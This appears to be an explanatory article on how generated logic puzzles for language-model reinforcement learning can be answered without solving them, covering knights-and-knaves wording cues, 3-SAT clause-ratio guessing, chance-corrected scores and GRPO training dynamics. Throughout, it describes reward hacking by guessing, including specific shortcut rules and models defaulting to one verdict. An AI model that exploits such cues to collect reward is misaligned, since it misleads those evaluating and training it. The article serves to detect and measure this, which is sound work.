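# Skewed answer distributions and guessable solutions in generated logic puzzles

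## How a generated puzzle can be answered without being solved

In procedural puzzle generation, a computer program draws a puzzle at random from some family, such as Sudoku grids or riddles about liars and truth-tellers, and supplies the correct answer. Developers of large language models use such programs to produce training problems, because a program can keep making new puzzles after the human-written ones run out. But in many puzzle families, one answer is correct far more often than the others, or some surface feature of the puzzle tends to go with a particular answer. A model can then answer correctly and be rewarded without doing the reasoning the designers intended.

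### Generators and verifiers

A generator program samples puzzles of one kind together with their correct answers, and a verifier program checks a model's answer and returns a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) calls this combination an environment and defines it as a text template, a generator that fills the template with random parameters at a chosen difficulty, and a verifier that turns any output into a number. In its simplest example, sorting, the generator draws an array, the template turns it into a question, and the verifier runs an ordinary sorting program and compares the results. For Sudoku, the generator blanks out cells in a finished grid, and the verifier needs no stored solution because it checks that the completed grid obeys the rules.

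Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the training method that uses these programs. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy receives a puzzle and produces several responses, called rollouts, the verifier scores each one, and an update makes the rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely. In the standard version, given in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The reasoning before the answer doesn't affect the reward. A policy that gives the correct answer 70% of the time earns an average reward of 0.7, whether it deduces the answer or reaches it without deducing it.

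*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used open Python library of such programs, of the same name, with over 100 generators and their verifiers, from algebra to board games. In the example on the library's package page, one command creates ten questions about counting animals' legs and another, `score_answer`, grades an answer. Larger suites followed. RLVE has 400 environments, and *TRON* (2026) adds 520 in which the puzzle is an image.

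Stojanovski and colleagues built the library on three principles: a program must be able to check answers to every task, adjustable parameters must control the difficulty, and tasks should have large solution spaces. They justify the third as "rewarding generalizable strategies above overfitting and mitigating reward hacking". Reward hacking means collecting reward in a way the designers did not intend, and guessing is a mild form of it. The third principle is sound, and many of the tasks follow it. For example, a solver cannot realistically guess the product of two polynomials.

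Other tasks in the same library have very few possible answers. In `acre`, the model sees which combinations of objects switched on a detector and must say whether the detector's light will be on, off or undetermined for a new combination. The default `knights_knaves` puzzle has two people, each either a truth-teller or a liar, so it has four possible answers. Reasoning Gym's example gallery also includes tasks with only two possible answers, True and False. In one of them, `ransom_note`, the model must say whether the letters of one string are enough to spell another.

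A large solution space does not guarantee that answers are hard to guess either. In the library's `shortest_path` task, the answer is a list of moves through a grid, and a great many lists are possible. But blocked cells, set to 40% by default, can leave a grid with no route, and the correct answer is then the single word "infeasible". A model that always answers "infeasible" is right on every such grid. How easily answers can be guessed depends on the answer distribution, which is how often each possible answer is correct across the generator's puzzles.

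Stojanovski and colleagues report accuracies for each task and model, but their text gives no guessing baseline (the score a stated guessing strategy would get) for any task. On the hard settings, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 63.5% and Google's Gemma 3 27B averaged 20.3%. It would be useful to know how much of each average, especially Gemma's, came from the tasks with two, three or four possible answers. Baselines are easy to estimate because a generator returns the correct answer with each puzzle, so one can sample ten thousand puzzles and count how often the guessing strategy is right.

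Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) limit skew in the puzzle generator of *Reasoning Core*, a smaller suite of 28 task families. Their "balancing key" caps how often a declared feature, typically the answer label, may occur within a batch of puzzles. They did no reinforcement learning with the suite, so their work doesn't show how the cap affects a trained model.

### Blind guesses and cue-based guesses

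A blind guess is an answer chosen without using anything in the particular puzzle. The strongest is usually the majority guess, which always gives the most frequent correct answer. A cue-based guess uses only a surface feature of the puzzle. For `ransom_note`, a model could answer True whenever the note is short and the magazine is long. That cue fails on one of the library's own examples, where the note is "u" and the magazine has eleven letters, none of them "u". Whether the cue helps on average depends on how the generator chooses its strings. In other puzzle families, the useful cue is the wording of a truth-teller's statement, the number of clauses in a random logical formula, or the number of connections in a random graph.

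Guessing the most common answer and guessing from a cue in the puzzle need different remedies. Suppose a generator produces equal numbers of yes and no puzzles, but every yes puzzle is longer than every no puzzle. A model that looks only at length scores 100%, while blind guessing scores 50%. Capping the number of puzzles with each answer, as Lacombe and colleagues do, removes the advantage of guessing the most common answer but leaves the length cue intact.

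The expected score of a blind guess depends on how often each answer is correct. Suppose a task has three possible answers, A, B and C, which are correct on 70%, 20% and 10% of the puzzles. The majority guess, which is always A, scores 70%. Guessing at random in the same proportions as the correct answers scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54, or 54%. Guessing uniformly at random scores 33%.

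More generally, if answer i is correct with frequency pᵢ and a blind guesser gives it with frequency qᵢ, the expected accuracy is the sum of pᵢqᵢ over all answers. This is a weighted average of the pᵢ, so it can't exceed the largest pᵢ, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. A guesser who replaces some guesses of B or C with A therefore raises the expected reward.

### Correcting a score for chance

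A chance-corrected score rescales accuracy so that a stated guessing strategy scores 0 and perfect solving scores 1:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here "chance" is the accuracy of the chosen guesser, and the choice can change the conclusion. If a model gets 75% on the A/B/C task, its score against uniform guessing is (0.75 − 0.33) / 0.67, about 0.63, which looks like respectable skill. Against the majority guess, its score is (0.75 − 0.70) / 0.30, about 0.17. A paper that reports only "well above chance", with chance meaning one in three, doesn't show whether the model beats the majority guess.

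Two older statistics deal with skewed answers in other ways. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 to measure agreement between two raters, uses the same formula but computes chance as the sum of pᵢqᵢ from above, based on how often the model gives each answer. Every blind guesser has an expected kappa of 0, however it distributes its guesses. Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy on the A, B and C puzzles, giving each kind equal weight. Every blind guesser gets one in three, because its gains on one kind of puzzle are offset by losses on the others.

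The table compares the three guessers with two invented models that both score 75%. The first answers A by default and recognises a quarter of the B puzzles. The second gets three quarters of each kind right and splits its errors evenly between the two wrong answers.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Corrected against uniform guess | Corrected against majority guess | Cohen's kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
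| Uniform guess | 33% | 0 | −1.22 | 0 | 33% |
| Guess in proportion to frequency | 54% | 0.31 | −0.53 | 0 | 33% |
| Majority guess | 70% | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Model that mostly answers A | 75% | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 42% |
| Model equally good on each kind | 75% | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 75% |

The simple correction cannot distinguish the two models because it uses only their accuracy. Kappa and balanced accuracy can distinguish them, but both have drawbacks. Kappa's zero point depends on how often the model gives each answer, so two models with the same accuracy on the same puzzles can get different scores, and a reader needs the answer counts to see why. Balanced accuracy gives a C puzzle seven times the weight of an A puzzle, so it does not describe performance on the generator's actual output, and it is noisy when the test has few C puzzles.

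None of these measures detects cue-based guessing by default. The length-reader above would have a kappa of 1 and a balanced accuracy of 100%. The only protection is to turn the cue into an explicit guessing strategy, run it on the puzzles, and use its accuracy as "chance" in the simple formula. The simple formula is therefore often the most useful of the three, provided the author states which guessing strategy was used.

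### Many tries at the same puzzle

Researchers often evaluate models with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k tries succeeds. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass@k averages this chance over the problems. Since p is unknown in practice, pass@k is usually estimated by drawing more than k samples per problem and computing the fraction of all possible selections of k samples that include a correct one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses this estimate with 256 samples.

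Random guessing scores high on the measure when puzzles have few possible answers. On yes/no puzzles, a coin-flipper has p = 0.5, so in eight tries it gets at least one right answer on 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%, of them. With three equally likely guesses the figure is 96%, and with the four possible answers of a two-person truth-teller puzzle it is 90%. Always guessing the majority answer scores 70% on the A/B/C task for any number of tries, because the guess never changes.

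Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, found the same problem in mathematics. On one set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values, an untrained model reached a pass@k of 100% at 8,192 tries. A guesser choosing uniformly among those values would need only about 200 tries to be right at least once on 99.9% of the problems. The perfect score is therefore not evidence of reasoning, though it doesn't prove that the model was guessing.

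Yue and colleagues, who use pass@k to argue that RLVR adds no new reasoning abilities, checked by hand whether correct answers were lucky guesses. They took the grade-school word problems that a model solved on some tries but fewer than 5% of them, and read the reasoning behind the correct answers. At least one correct answer had valid reasoning on 24 of 25 such problems for the untrained model and 23 of 25 for the trained model. On a harder competition set, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. This is a reasonable defence of pass@k for problems with open numerical answers, where lucky guesses are rare, but not for yes/no puzzles, where random guessing is right half the time and one valid argument among many correct answers would be little evidence that the rest were validly reasoned.

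Dragoi and colleagues suggest a different measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the tries succeed. On five mathematics tasks, the untrained model solved 14.9% of the problems in at least a fifth of its tries, but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study on medical records, similarly requires the correct answer to appear clearly more often than random guessing would produce it on tasks with few possible labels.

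Such thresholds detect the coin-flipper, whose Cover@τ drops to zero once τ exceeds one half. They don't detect a model that always gives the same answer. Dragoi and colleagues explain their measure by comparing two imaginary models, one that succeeds half the time on every problem and one that always succeeds on half the problems and never on the rest. They describe the second as solving fewer problems more consistently. A model that always answers yes has that same profile on a balanced set of yes/no puzzles.

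### What training does with a lucky guess

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares a model's responses with each other. For each puzzle the policy produces a group of rollouts, eight in Stojanovski and colleagues' published training configuration, and the verifier scores them all. Each rollout then receives an advantage, the signed weight with which the training step makes it more or less likely:

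advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If seven of eight are correct, each correct rollout gets only +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65, so rare outcomes get the largest weights. If only one of eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 whether it found the argument or picked the right word by luck. If it was luck, the update reinforces whatever text came before that word.

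If all eight rewards are equal, each equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the puzzle. Zeng and colleagues therefore discard such puzzles and sample others until the batch is full. They call the share of puzzles that pass this filter the effective prompt ratio, and they read a high ratio as a sign that the problems are of suitable difficulty for the policy. This is reasonable for tasks with large answer spaces but not for yes/no puzzles, where a policy that guesses by coin flip would have a ratio above 99%, because eight flips are all right or all wrong in only one group in 128 on average. If one answer is more common than the other, training can drift towards a policy that always gives the same answer. Such a policy has a ratio of zero, so the correctness reward gives it no signal to change.

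Guessing can also trigger a premature step in a curriculum, a schedule that makes the puzzles harder as the model improves. Zeng and colleagues raise the difficulty when accuracy at the current level reaches 90%. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model to spell words backwards and moved to longer words once performance exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. Reversed words are hard to guess, so passing the threshold there reflected skill. On the A/B/C task, a model that always gives the most common answer would score about 70%, and a slightly lucky run of puzzles would move it up to the next level.

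## Knights and knaves: what the wording of a statement gives away

Knights and knaves puzzles are set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each islander makes a statement, and the solver has to work out who is which. According to CS50's *Knights*, a programming exercise from a Harvard course, the logician Raymond Smullyan published a collection of these puzzles in 1978. They suit automatic generation because they all follow the rule that a person is a knight exactly when that person's statement is true.

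A guesser who looks only at whether a statement contains "and", "or" or "if" is right much more often than one who guesses uniformly. An answer labels each person a knight or a knave, so a puzzle with n people has 2ⁿ possible answers and a uniform guess is right with probability 2⁻ⁿ. That is one in eight for three people and one in 256 for eight.

### How the generators build a puzzle

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator that gives each person a random statement. It builds the statements from simple claims that someone is a knight or a knave, which it can negate or combine with "and", "or", "if ... then" and "if and only if". By default, a statement has at most one such operation, applied to at most two claims. A solver program looks for role assignments in which every knight's statement is true and every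 knave's is false. With eight people there are only 256 assignments, so a computer can try them all. The generator keeps the puzzle if exactly one assignment works.

Reasoning Gym's `knights_knaves` task generates puzzles the same way, and its published puzzles have the same limits on statement size. The knights and knaves may instead be sages and fools or angels and devils, and the speakers may "remark", "declare" or "assert" their statements. These variations in wording don't affect the logic or the cue described next.

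### What "and" and "or" reveal about the speaker

If a speaker, A, makes a statement that does not mention A, the roles of the other people determine whether it is true. A must be a knight if it is true and a knave if it is false, so each arrangement of the other people's roles leaves A exactly one possible role. The share of consistent assignments in which A is a knight therefore equals the share in which A's statement is true.

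If A says "B and C are knights", the statement is true in one of the four possible arrangements of B and C, so A is a knight in a quarter of the assignments consistent with it. The same holds for any two claims about different people joined by "and", such as "B is a knave and C is a knight". "X or Y" is false only when both claims are false, and "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so the speaker of either is a knight in three quarters of the assignments. "X if and only if Y" and simple claims about one other person are true half the time, so they give no hint about the speaker.

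A guesser can therefore call everyone who says "and" a knave and everyone who says "or" or "if" a knight, and expect to be right about three speakers in four. If the speakers were independent, this would solve (3/4)³, or 42%, of three-person puzzles, compared with 12.5% for uniform guessing, provided every speaker uses one of these three connectives. If only half of them do, and the guesser tosses a coin for the rest, the accuracy per speaker falls to 5/8 and the share of three-person puzzles solved falls to 24%.

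| People | Uniform guess | All statements informative | Half of statements informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 56% | 39% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 42% | 24% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 24% | 9.5% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 10% | 2.3% |

These figures are approximate because they are calculated for each statement separately, while the statements in a real puzzle must be consistent with one another. They also include puzzles that the generator later discards because they don't have exactly one solution.

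In the following puzzle, the wording of the statements is enough to guess the whole answer. A says "B and C are knights", B says "A or C is a knave", and C says "A and B are knights". To solve it by deduction, suppose that A is a knight. Then B and C are knights too, which makes B's statement false, a contradiction. So A is a knave, which makes B's statement true and B a knight. C's statement is false because A is a knave, so C is a knave. The only solution is that A and C are knaves and B is a knight. A guesser who assumes that "and" statements come from knaves and "or" statements come from knights gets the same answer without any deduction.

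The cue can also fail on a puzzle with the same three connectives. Suppose A says "B is a knight and C is a knave", C says "A and B are knaves", and B's statement is unchanged. If C were a knight, A and B would be knaves, but B's statement would be true, so C must be a knave. B's statement is then true, so B is a knight. A's statement is therefore also true, and the solution is knight, knight, knave. The guesser still answers knave, knight, knave and gets A wrong. Such pairs of puzzles are useful in a test set because no rule based on connectives alone can solve both.

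Balancing the answers would not remove the cue. Swapping "knight" and "knave" throughout each statement and then negating the result turns any puzzle into its mirror image, in which each person has the opposite role. In the first puzzle above, A would now say "B or C is a knight", B would say "A and C are knaves", and C would say "A or B is a knight". The solution is knight, knave, knight. A training set that included the mirror image of every puzzle would have exactly as many knights as knaves, and each answer would be as common as its opposite. But the negation also swaps "and" with "or", so someone guessing from the connectives would get both puzzles right.

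### Statements that settle their speaker's role

Some published puzzles have statements that reveal the speaker's role on their own. In one two-person puzzle from Reasoning Gym's generator, Aria says "Zoey is a knave or Zoey is a knight". This is true whatever Zoey is, so Aria is a knight. Zoey says "Aria is a knave and Aria is a knight", which can't be true, so Zoey is a knave. The puzzle has one solution and passes the generator's check, but solving it takes no reasoning about how the two statements interact. A model only has to learn that a speaker who names the same person twice is a knight if the statement uses "or" and a knave if it uses "and".

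"Zoey is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave" is also false in every case, so its speaker must be a knave. Larger puzzles contain such statements too. In one of the nine-person puzzles in *training knight knave 9*, a dataset made with Reasoning Gym, Benjamin says that Alexander is both a sage and a fool, so Benjamin must be a fool.

A speaker who begins "if I am a knight" gives away just as much. If a knave said "if I am a knight then Zoey is a knave", the statement would be automatically true, and knaves can't say true things. The speaker is therefore a knight, so the statement is true and Zoey is a knave. In a two-person puzzle, this one sentence is enough to solve it. After making this short deduction once, a model can recognise the opening words and skip the deduction.

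The generator can easily remove statements that are always true or always false by evaluating each statement under every role assignment and redrawing any whose truth value never changes. Removing the ordinary three-in-four cue takes a different procedure. The generator could, for example, first choose the roles by coin flips, pick each speaker's connective independently of the role, and then redraw the claims until the statement has the truth value the role requires. Connective and role would then be unrelated when the statements are drawn, but keeping only puzzles with a single solution could restore some of the relation.

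### What the one-solution filter does to the mix

Because the filter keeps only puzzles with exactly one solution, it has the side effect of discarding every puzzle made only of accusations ("B is a knave") and endorsements ("B is a knight"). If A endorses B, the two must have the same role, and if A accuses B, they must have opposite roles. Swapping every role on the island preserves both relationships, so any solution to such a puzzle can be turned into a second one.

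To pass the filter, a puzzle needs at least one statement of another kind. Suppose that in two-person puzzles half of all statements are simple claims about the other person, and the other half are always true or always false. A quarter of the puzzles then have two simple claims, and the filter removes them all. The other three quarters have exactly one solution, so they pass. In the puzzles that remain, two thirds of the statements are always true or always false, up from half before filtering.

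Of the first 87 puzzles in a published set of two-person puzzles from Reasoning Gym's generator, 35 have one simple claim and none has two. Giveaway statements, which are always true or always false, are also more common than chance would suggest. No speaker in these puzzles claims to be a knave, which leaves three possible claims and three ways to pair them. One of the three pairs consists of opposite claims about the other person. If the generator drew the pairs evenly, a third of the statements with "and", "or" or "if and only if" would be giveaways, but 56 of the 104 are.

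The share of puzzles the filter removes depends on how solutions are spread among random puzzles. Suppose a random statement is true with probability p whatever the roles are, which is roughly the case if the generator calls people knights and knaves equally often. An assignment with k knights among n people then solves a random puzzle with probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. These probabilities sum to 1 over all assignments, so a random puzzle has one solution on average, but many have none and others have several. Xie and colleagues found that only about 30% of 100,000 random eight-person puzzles had exactly one solution.

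The same formula shows why blind guesses do badly on large puzzles. If a third of the statements are simple claims and the rest are split equally among the four connectives, p is about 0.54, so the best blind guess is that everyone is a knight. For nine people, this guess has about a 0.4% chance of being right before the filter, which is twice the uniform rate but still negligible. A model that guesses successfully on puzzles of this size must be using the wording.

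### Counting roles in published puzzles

The nine-person dataset *training knight knave 9* and the two-person set belong to a collection released with the paper *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* In the first 28 nine-person puzzles, 135 of the 252 speakers (54%) are knights, which matches the formula's estimate. In the first 87 two-person puzzles, 86 of the 174 are knights.

The roles appear balanced overall but not when sorted by connective. The table covers all 139 statements with a connective in those two-person puzzles and 138 statements from the nine-person puzzles, mostly from the first six or seven speakers in each.

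| Form of statement | Predicted share of knights | Knights, nine-person puzzles | Knights, two-person puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 25% | 5 of 34 | 1 of 26 |
| X or Y | 75% | 31 of 39 | 30 of 36 |
| If X then Y | 75% | 20 of 33 | 31 of 35 |
| X if and only if Y | 50% | 16 of 32 | 5 of 42 |

One rule is to guess that a speaker whose statement uses "and" is a knave and one whose statement uses "or" or "if" is a knight. In the nine-person puzzles, this rule correctly identifies 80 of the 106 speakers to whom it applies. This 75% matches the calculated rate, although "if" is a weaker sign of a knight than expected and "and" is a stronger sign of a knave. With so few statements, these differences could be due to chance.

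Wording gives away far more in the two-person puzzles. There are only two people to talk about, so speakers often name the same person twice or mention themselves. Of the 26 "and" statements, 17 are contradictions, and 18 of the 36 "or" statements are true in every case. Half of the "if and only if" statements are also contradictions, so in these puzzles the connective strongly suggests that the speaker is a knave, although it should give no hint. Another 16 statements begin with "if" followed by the speaker's claim to be a knight. In 62 of the 87 puzzles, at least one speaker's role follows from that speaker's statement alone.

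A guesser who uses "and", "or" and "if" as above and tosses a coin for every other speaker would get both roles right in 51% of these 87 puzzles on average. Uniform guessing gets 25%, and the best blind guess, that the first speaker is a knight and the second a knave, gets 31%. The independence assumption introduces little error here, since the guesser gets 72% of individual speakers right and 0.72 squared is about 0.52, close to the actual 51%. If the guesser also treats "if and only if" as a sign of a knave and simple claims as a sign of a knight, the score rises to 64%, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the extra rules come from the same puzzles.

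### Reading reported accuracies against the cue

A score on these puzzles is more informative when compared with what a guesser could score from wording cues alone. Apart from OpenAI's o1, no model that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 solved more than 70% of two-person puzzles or 11% of eight-person ones, though today's models are far stronger. The 70% is well above the 25% expected from uniform guessing, but much closer to the 51% a guesser could get from three connectives if the puzzles in that test had a similar mix of statements. On eight-person puzzles, 11% is nearly thirty times the uniform rate, but a guesser could reach 10% if every statement used an informative connective. A more realistic mix would give the guesser about 2%, so the models were probably doing more than reading connectives, though accuracy alone can't confirm this.

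The training results are more convincing. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, giving it the final answers but no reasoning steps. The model scored near zero on such puzzles before training and solved 52% of new ones afterwards, about five times the expected maximum for the three-connective rule. It may have used the cue as a starting point, but it must have learned something else.

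*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* describes a test that was designed to detect memorised answers but also works well for detecting cue-based guessing. The test replaces one claim inside a statement with another that changes the solution, then checks whether a model that solved the original puzzle also solves the altered one. If the connectives stay the same, a model that reads only connectives repeats its old answer, which is now wrong. The paper's memorisation score is the share of puzzles that a model solves in the original form but not consistently after such changes. The score was around 50% for eight-person training puzzles.

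Xie and colleagues sort behaviours into solving by memory, solving by reasoning, and not solving at all, for example by random guessing. A model that guesses from cues in the wording fits none of these, since it gets many original puzzles right and fails on the altered versions without having memorised anything. For puzzles the model saw in training, the score can't distinguish memorisation from cue-based guessing. Scores on unseen puzzles can, because the model has no stored answer to repeat. They found that these scores were generally lower than on the training puzzles, which supports their view that memory explains part of the effect.

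### Credit for partly correct answers

The discussion so far assumes that an answer earns nothing unless every role is right, which is how Xie and colleagues score their tests. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) uses their puzzles, with three to seven people, for reinforcement learning and rewards the correct format and a correct final assignment. Other researchers add a penalty for wrong answers. Under the all-or-nothing rule, larger puzzles are harder to guess because they have more roles to get right. With half of the statements informative, the connective reader's expected score drops from 24% with three people to under 4% with seven. The *Sharpness-Guided* paper reports accuracy for each puzzle size as well as overall, so readers can compare each result with the guessing score for that size.

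A designer might prefer to give credit for each correct role, so that a model with eight of nine roles right gets a higher reward than one with four. Each task in Reasoning Gym has its own scoring function, and Stojanovski and colleagues explain on the library's package page how to use the score as the training reward. They do not state there whether the function for knights and knaves gives partial credit. Anyone training on the task should check, because partial credit changes a guesser's reward by a large factor.

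If the reward is the fraction of roles that are correct, a model that calls everyone a knight earns an average of 0.54 on the 28 nine-person puzzles counted above, though it solves none of them. The connective reader, tossing a coin where it has no cue, would earn about 0.63. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the expected reward for nine people is below 0.01 for the first strategy and about 0.015 for the second. An average reward of 0.6 under partial credit would therefore be poor evidence of reasoning, even though it could suggest that a model solves most of its puzzles.

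The scoring rule also affects what GRPO can learn from. Suppose an untrained policy guesses each role at random in nine-person puzzles, with eight rollouts per group. Under the all-or-nothing rule, all eight rollouts are wrong in about 98% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from them. With credit for each role, rewards differ within almost every group, so training can begin. But rollouts that call the "and" speakers knaves and the "or" speakers knights will tend to score above their group's average, so the connective rule is probably among the first things the policy would learn.

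A reward for good formatting doesn't have this effect. Stojanovski and colleagues add 0.2 for correct formatting to an accuracy reward of 1.0. Once every rollout in a group has the right format, all receive the same 0.2, so the advantages depend only on accuracy.

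## Random satisfiability formulas: guessing from the number of clauses

In knights and knaves puzzles, the wording of the statements gives answers away. In random satisfiability puzzles, the number of conditions is often enough.

A satisfiability puzzle consists of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions called clauses. A clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The list is called a formula. It is satisfiable if some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. The clauses "A or B" and "(not A) or B" are satisfiable together, because both are true when B is true. Adding the clause "not B" makes the formula unsatisfiable, because B must now be false and A would have to be both true and false.

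In 3-SAT, every clause has exactly three literals. A generator of random 3-SAT formulas picks three different variables for each clause and negates each variable with probability one half. A solver program then determines the correct answer, satisfiable or unsatisfiable. A formula with 75 variables and 300 clauses has a clause-to-variable ratio of 4.

### Why the ratio predicts the verdict

A three-literal clause is false only if all three literals are false, so any given assignment makes a random clause true with probability 7/8. With N variables there are 2ᴺ assignments, and at ratio r there are rN clauses. The average number of satisfying assignments per formula is therefore

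2ᴺ × (7/8)ʳᴺ

For 75 variables, this average is about 23 million at ratio 3.5, 150,000 at 4.0, 1,000 at 4.5, 7 at 5.0 and 0.05 at 5.5. Every satisfiable formula has at least one satisfying assignment, so the share of satisfiable formulas can't exceed the average number of satisfying assignments. At ratio 5.5, at most about 5% of the formulas are satisfiable, so someone who counts the clauses and answers "unsatisfiable" is right at least 95% of the time.

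The average number of satisfying assignments drops below 1 only at a ratio of about 5.2, but most formulas become unsatisfiable at a lower ratio. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, put the threshold for large formulas at about 4.26, and *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) gives 4.27. At 4.26, a formula with 75 variables still has about 11,000 satisfying assignments on average. This average is misleading because some formulas have huge numbers of satisfying assignments and the rest have none. A formula with one satisfying assignment usually has many more, which can be found by changing a few variables that no clause depends on.

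Well below the threshold, the clauses constrain the variables only loosely. At ratio 1, a variable appears in only three clauses on average, often with the same sign in all of them. Setting such a variable to match its sign satisfies all its clauses without making any others harder to satisfy. Once those clauses are removed, more variables appear with only one sign, and repeating the process usually satisfies the whole formula. At higher ratios this shortcut fails and a solver has to search, but almost all formulas remain satisfiable until the ratio gets close to 4.26. The shift from satisfiable to unsatisfiable is gradual for small formulas and sharper for large ones. Formulas near the threshold are also the hardest to solve.

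A guesser can therefore answer "satisfiable" below 4.26 clauses per variable and "unsatisfiable" above. If a generator uses a single ratio, this is the same as the majority guess. If it mixes ratios, this is a cue-based guess, which can work even when both answers are equally common. Suppose half the formulas have a ratio of 3 and half a ratio of 5.5, all with 75 variables. Guessing blindly would be right about 50% of the time, while guessing from the clause count would be right about 97% of the time or more.

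RandCSPBench, a dataset used in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, mixes ratios in this way. Its 3-SAT formulas have between 16 and 256 variables and 21 different ratios, from 3.0 to 5.0. Of the 8,400 formulas held back from training, 5,728 were satisfiable, so always answering "satisfiable" would give the right verdict 68% of the time. Guessing from the number of clauses should do considerably better. Neither guess helps in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, because a program tests the returned assignment against every clause.

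### Models that lean towards "satisfiable"

In tests published in July 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave language models random formulas with 75 variables, 320 at each of the ratios 3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5. The models included OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and GPT-5, from August 2025. The researchers asked for a step-by-step solution, a verdict, the number of guesses and backtracking steps, and, if the formula was satisfiable, a value for every variable.

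Most models were less accurate than a guess based only on the number of clauses. Their accuracy was at or near 100% at ratio 3.5 but fell towards zero from 5.0 upwards because they kept answering "satisfiable". The clearest exceptions were GPT-5 and o1, and o1 answered "unsatisfiable" more often than GPT-5 did. Only GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" steadily less often as the ratio rose, though this decline came later and was more gradual than the actual decline in satisfiable formulas.

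Zhang and colleagues treat a sharp drop near 4.26 as a sign of real reasoning. But a guesser who only counts clauses would produce the sharpest possible drop, so a drop proves little, although its absence is good evidence that a model isn't solving the formulas. GPT-5's partial decline could come from solving some formulas, from noticing that long formulas are usually unsatisfiable, or from both.

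The usual measures of a classifier are also unreliable here. Accuracy at a single ratio mostly reflects whether the model's favourite verdict happens to be the common one. F1 combines precision, the share of "satisfiable" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of satisfiable formulas that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 90% of the formulas are satisfiable, a model that always answers "satisfiable" has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. If none are satisfiable, recall is zero divided by zero, so F1 is undefined. Treating "unsatisfiable" as the class to find means F1 can be undefined at low ratios of clauses to variables instead, where there may be no unsatisfiable formulas.

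The Matthews correlation coefficient is meant to be fairer, because it measures the correlation between verdicts and correct answers. Let TP and TN be the numbers of correct "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" verdicts, and FP and FN the numbers of wrong ones. The coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A model that never answers "unsatisfiable" has TN + FN = 0, which makes the denominator zero. The same happens if all the formulas at a ratio are satisfiable, because then TN + FP = 0. Many of the coefficients in the experiment were therefore undefined. Pooling the five ratios would fix this for any model that gives both answers, but it would also give a high score to a model that only counts clauses.

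Zhang and colleagues next tested the models on formulas where counting clauses gives the wrong answer. They generated formulas with ratios from 3.5 to 4.0 and kept only the unsatisfiable ones, 70 for each of 13 sizes from 5 to 140 variables. The share of correct verdicts fell as the formulas grew, with sharp drops from 25 variables on. GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model stayed more accurate than the others, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku failed almost completely on larger formulas. Guessing from the number of clauses fails on this test, but a model that always answers "unsatisfiable" would get a perfect score.

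### Matched pairs

To stop either constant answer from scoring well, Zhang and colleagues turned each unsatisfiable formula into a matched pair by making a nearly identical satisfiable one. Their program tried up to three kinds of edit in order:

1. Flip one literal in a randomly chosen clause, for example from "A" to "not A".
2. Replace one literal with a different variable.
3. Delete a clause.

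The editing stopped as soon as MiniSat, a standard solver, found the formula satisfiable. The researchers then measured the accurate differentiation rate, the share of pairs in which a model gets both verdicts right.

Each formula size had 70 pairs. Most models did well on the smallest formulas, but from 25 variables on, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 0.5 and an accurate differentiation rate that was often below 0.2. GPT-5's rate was 0.79 with 25 variables and 0.35 with 50, but only about 20% of its runs with 50 variables finished. At most about 14 of the 70 pairs can therefore have had two finished runs, so the 0.35 must be a share of the completed pairs and is very rough.

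Guessing provides a baseline for these rates. A model that always gives the same verdict scores 0, because it gets exactly one formula in each pair right. A model that answers "satisfiable" with probability q, independently each time, scores q(1 − q) on average. The highest possible average is 25%, from a coin flip (q = 0.5). At q = 0.8, the score is 16%, although accuracy on individual formulas is 50%.

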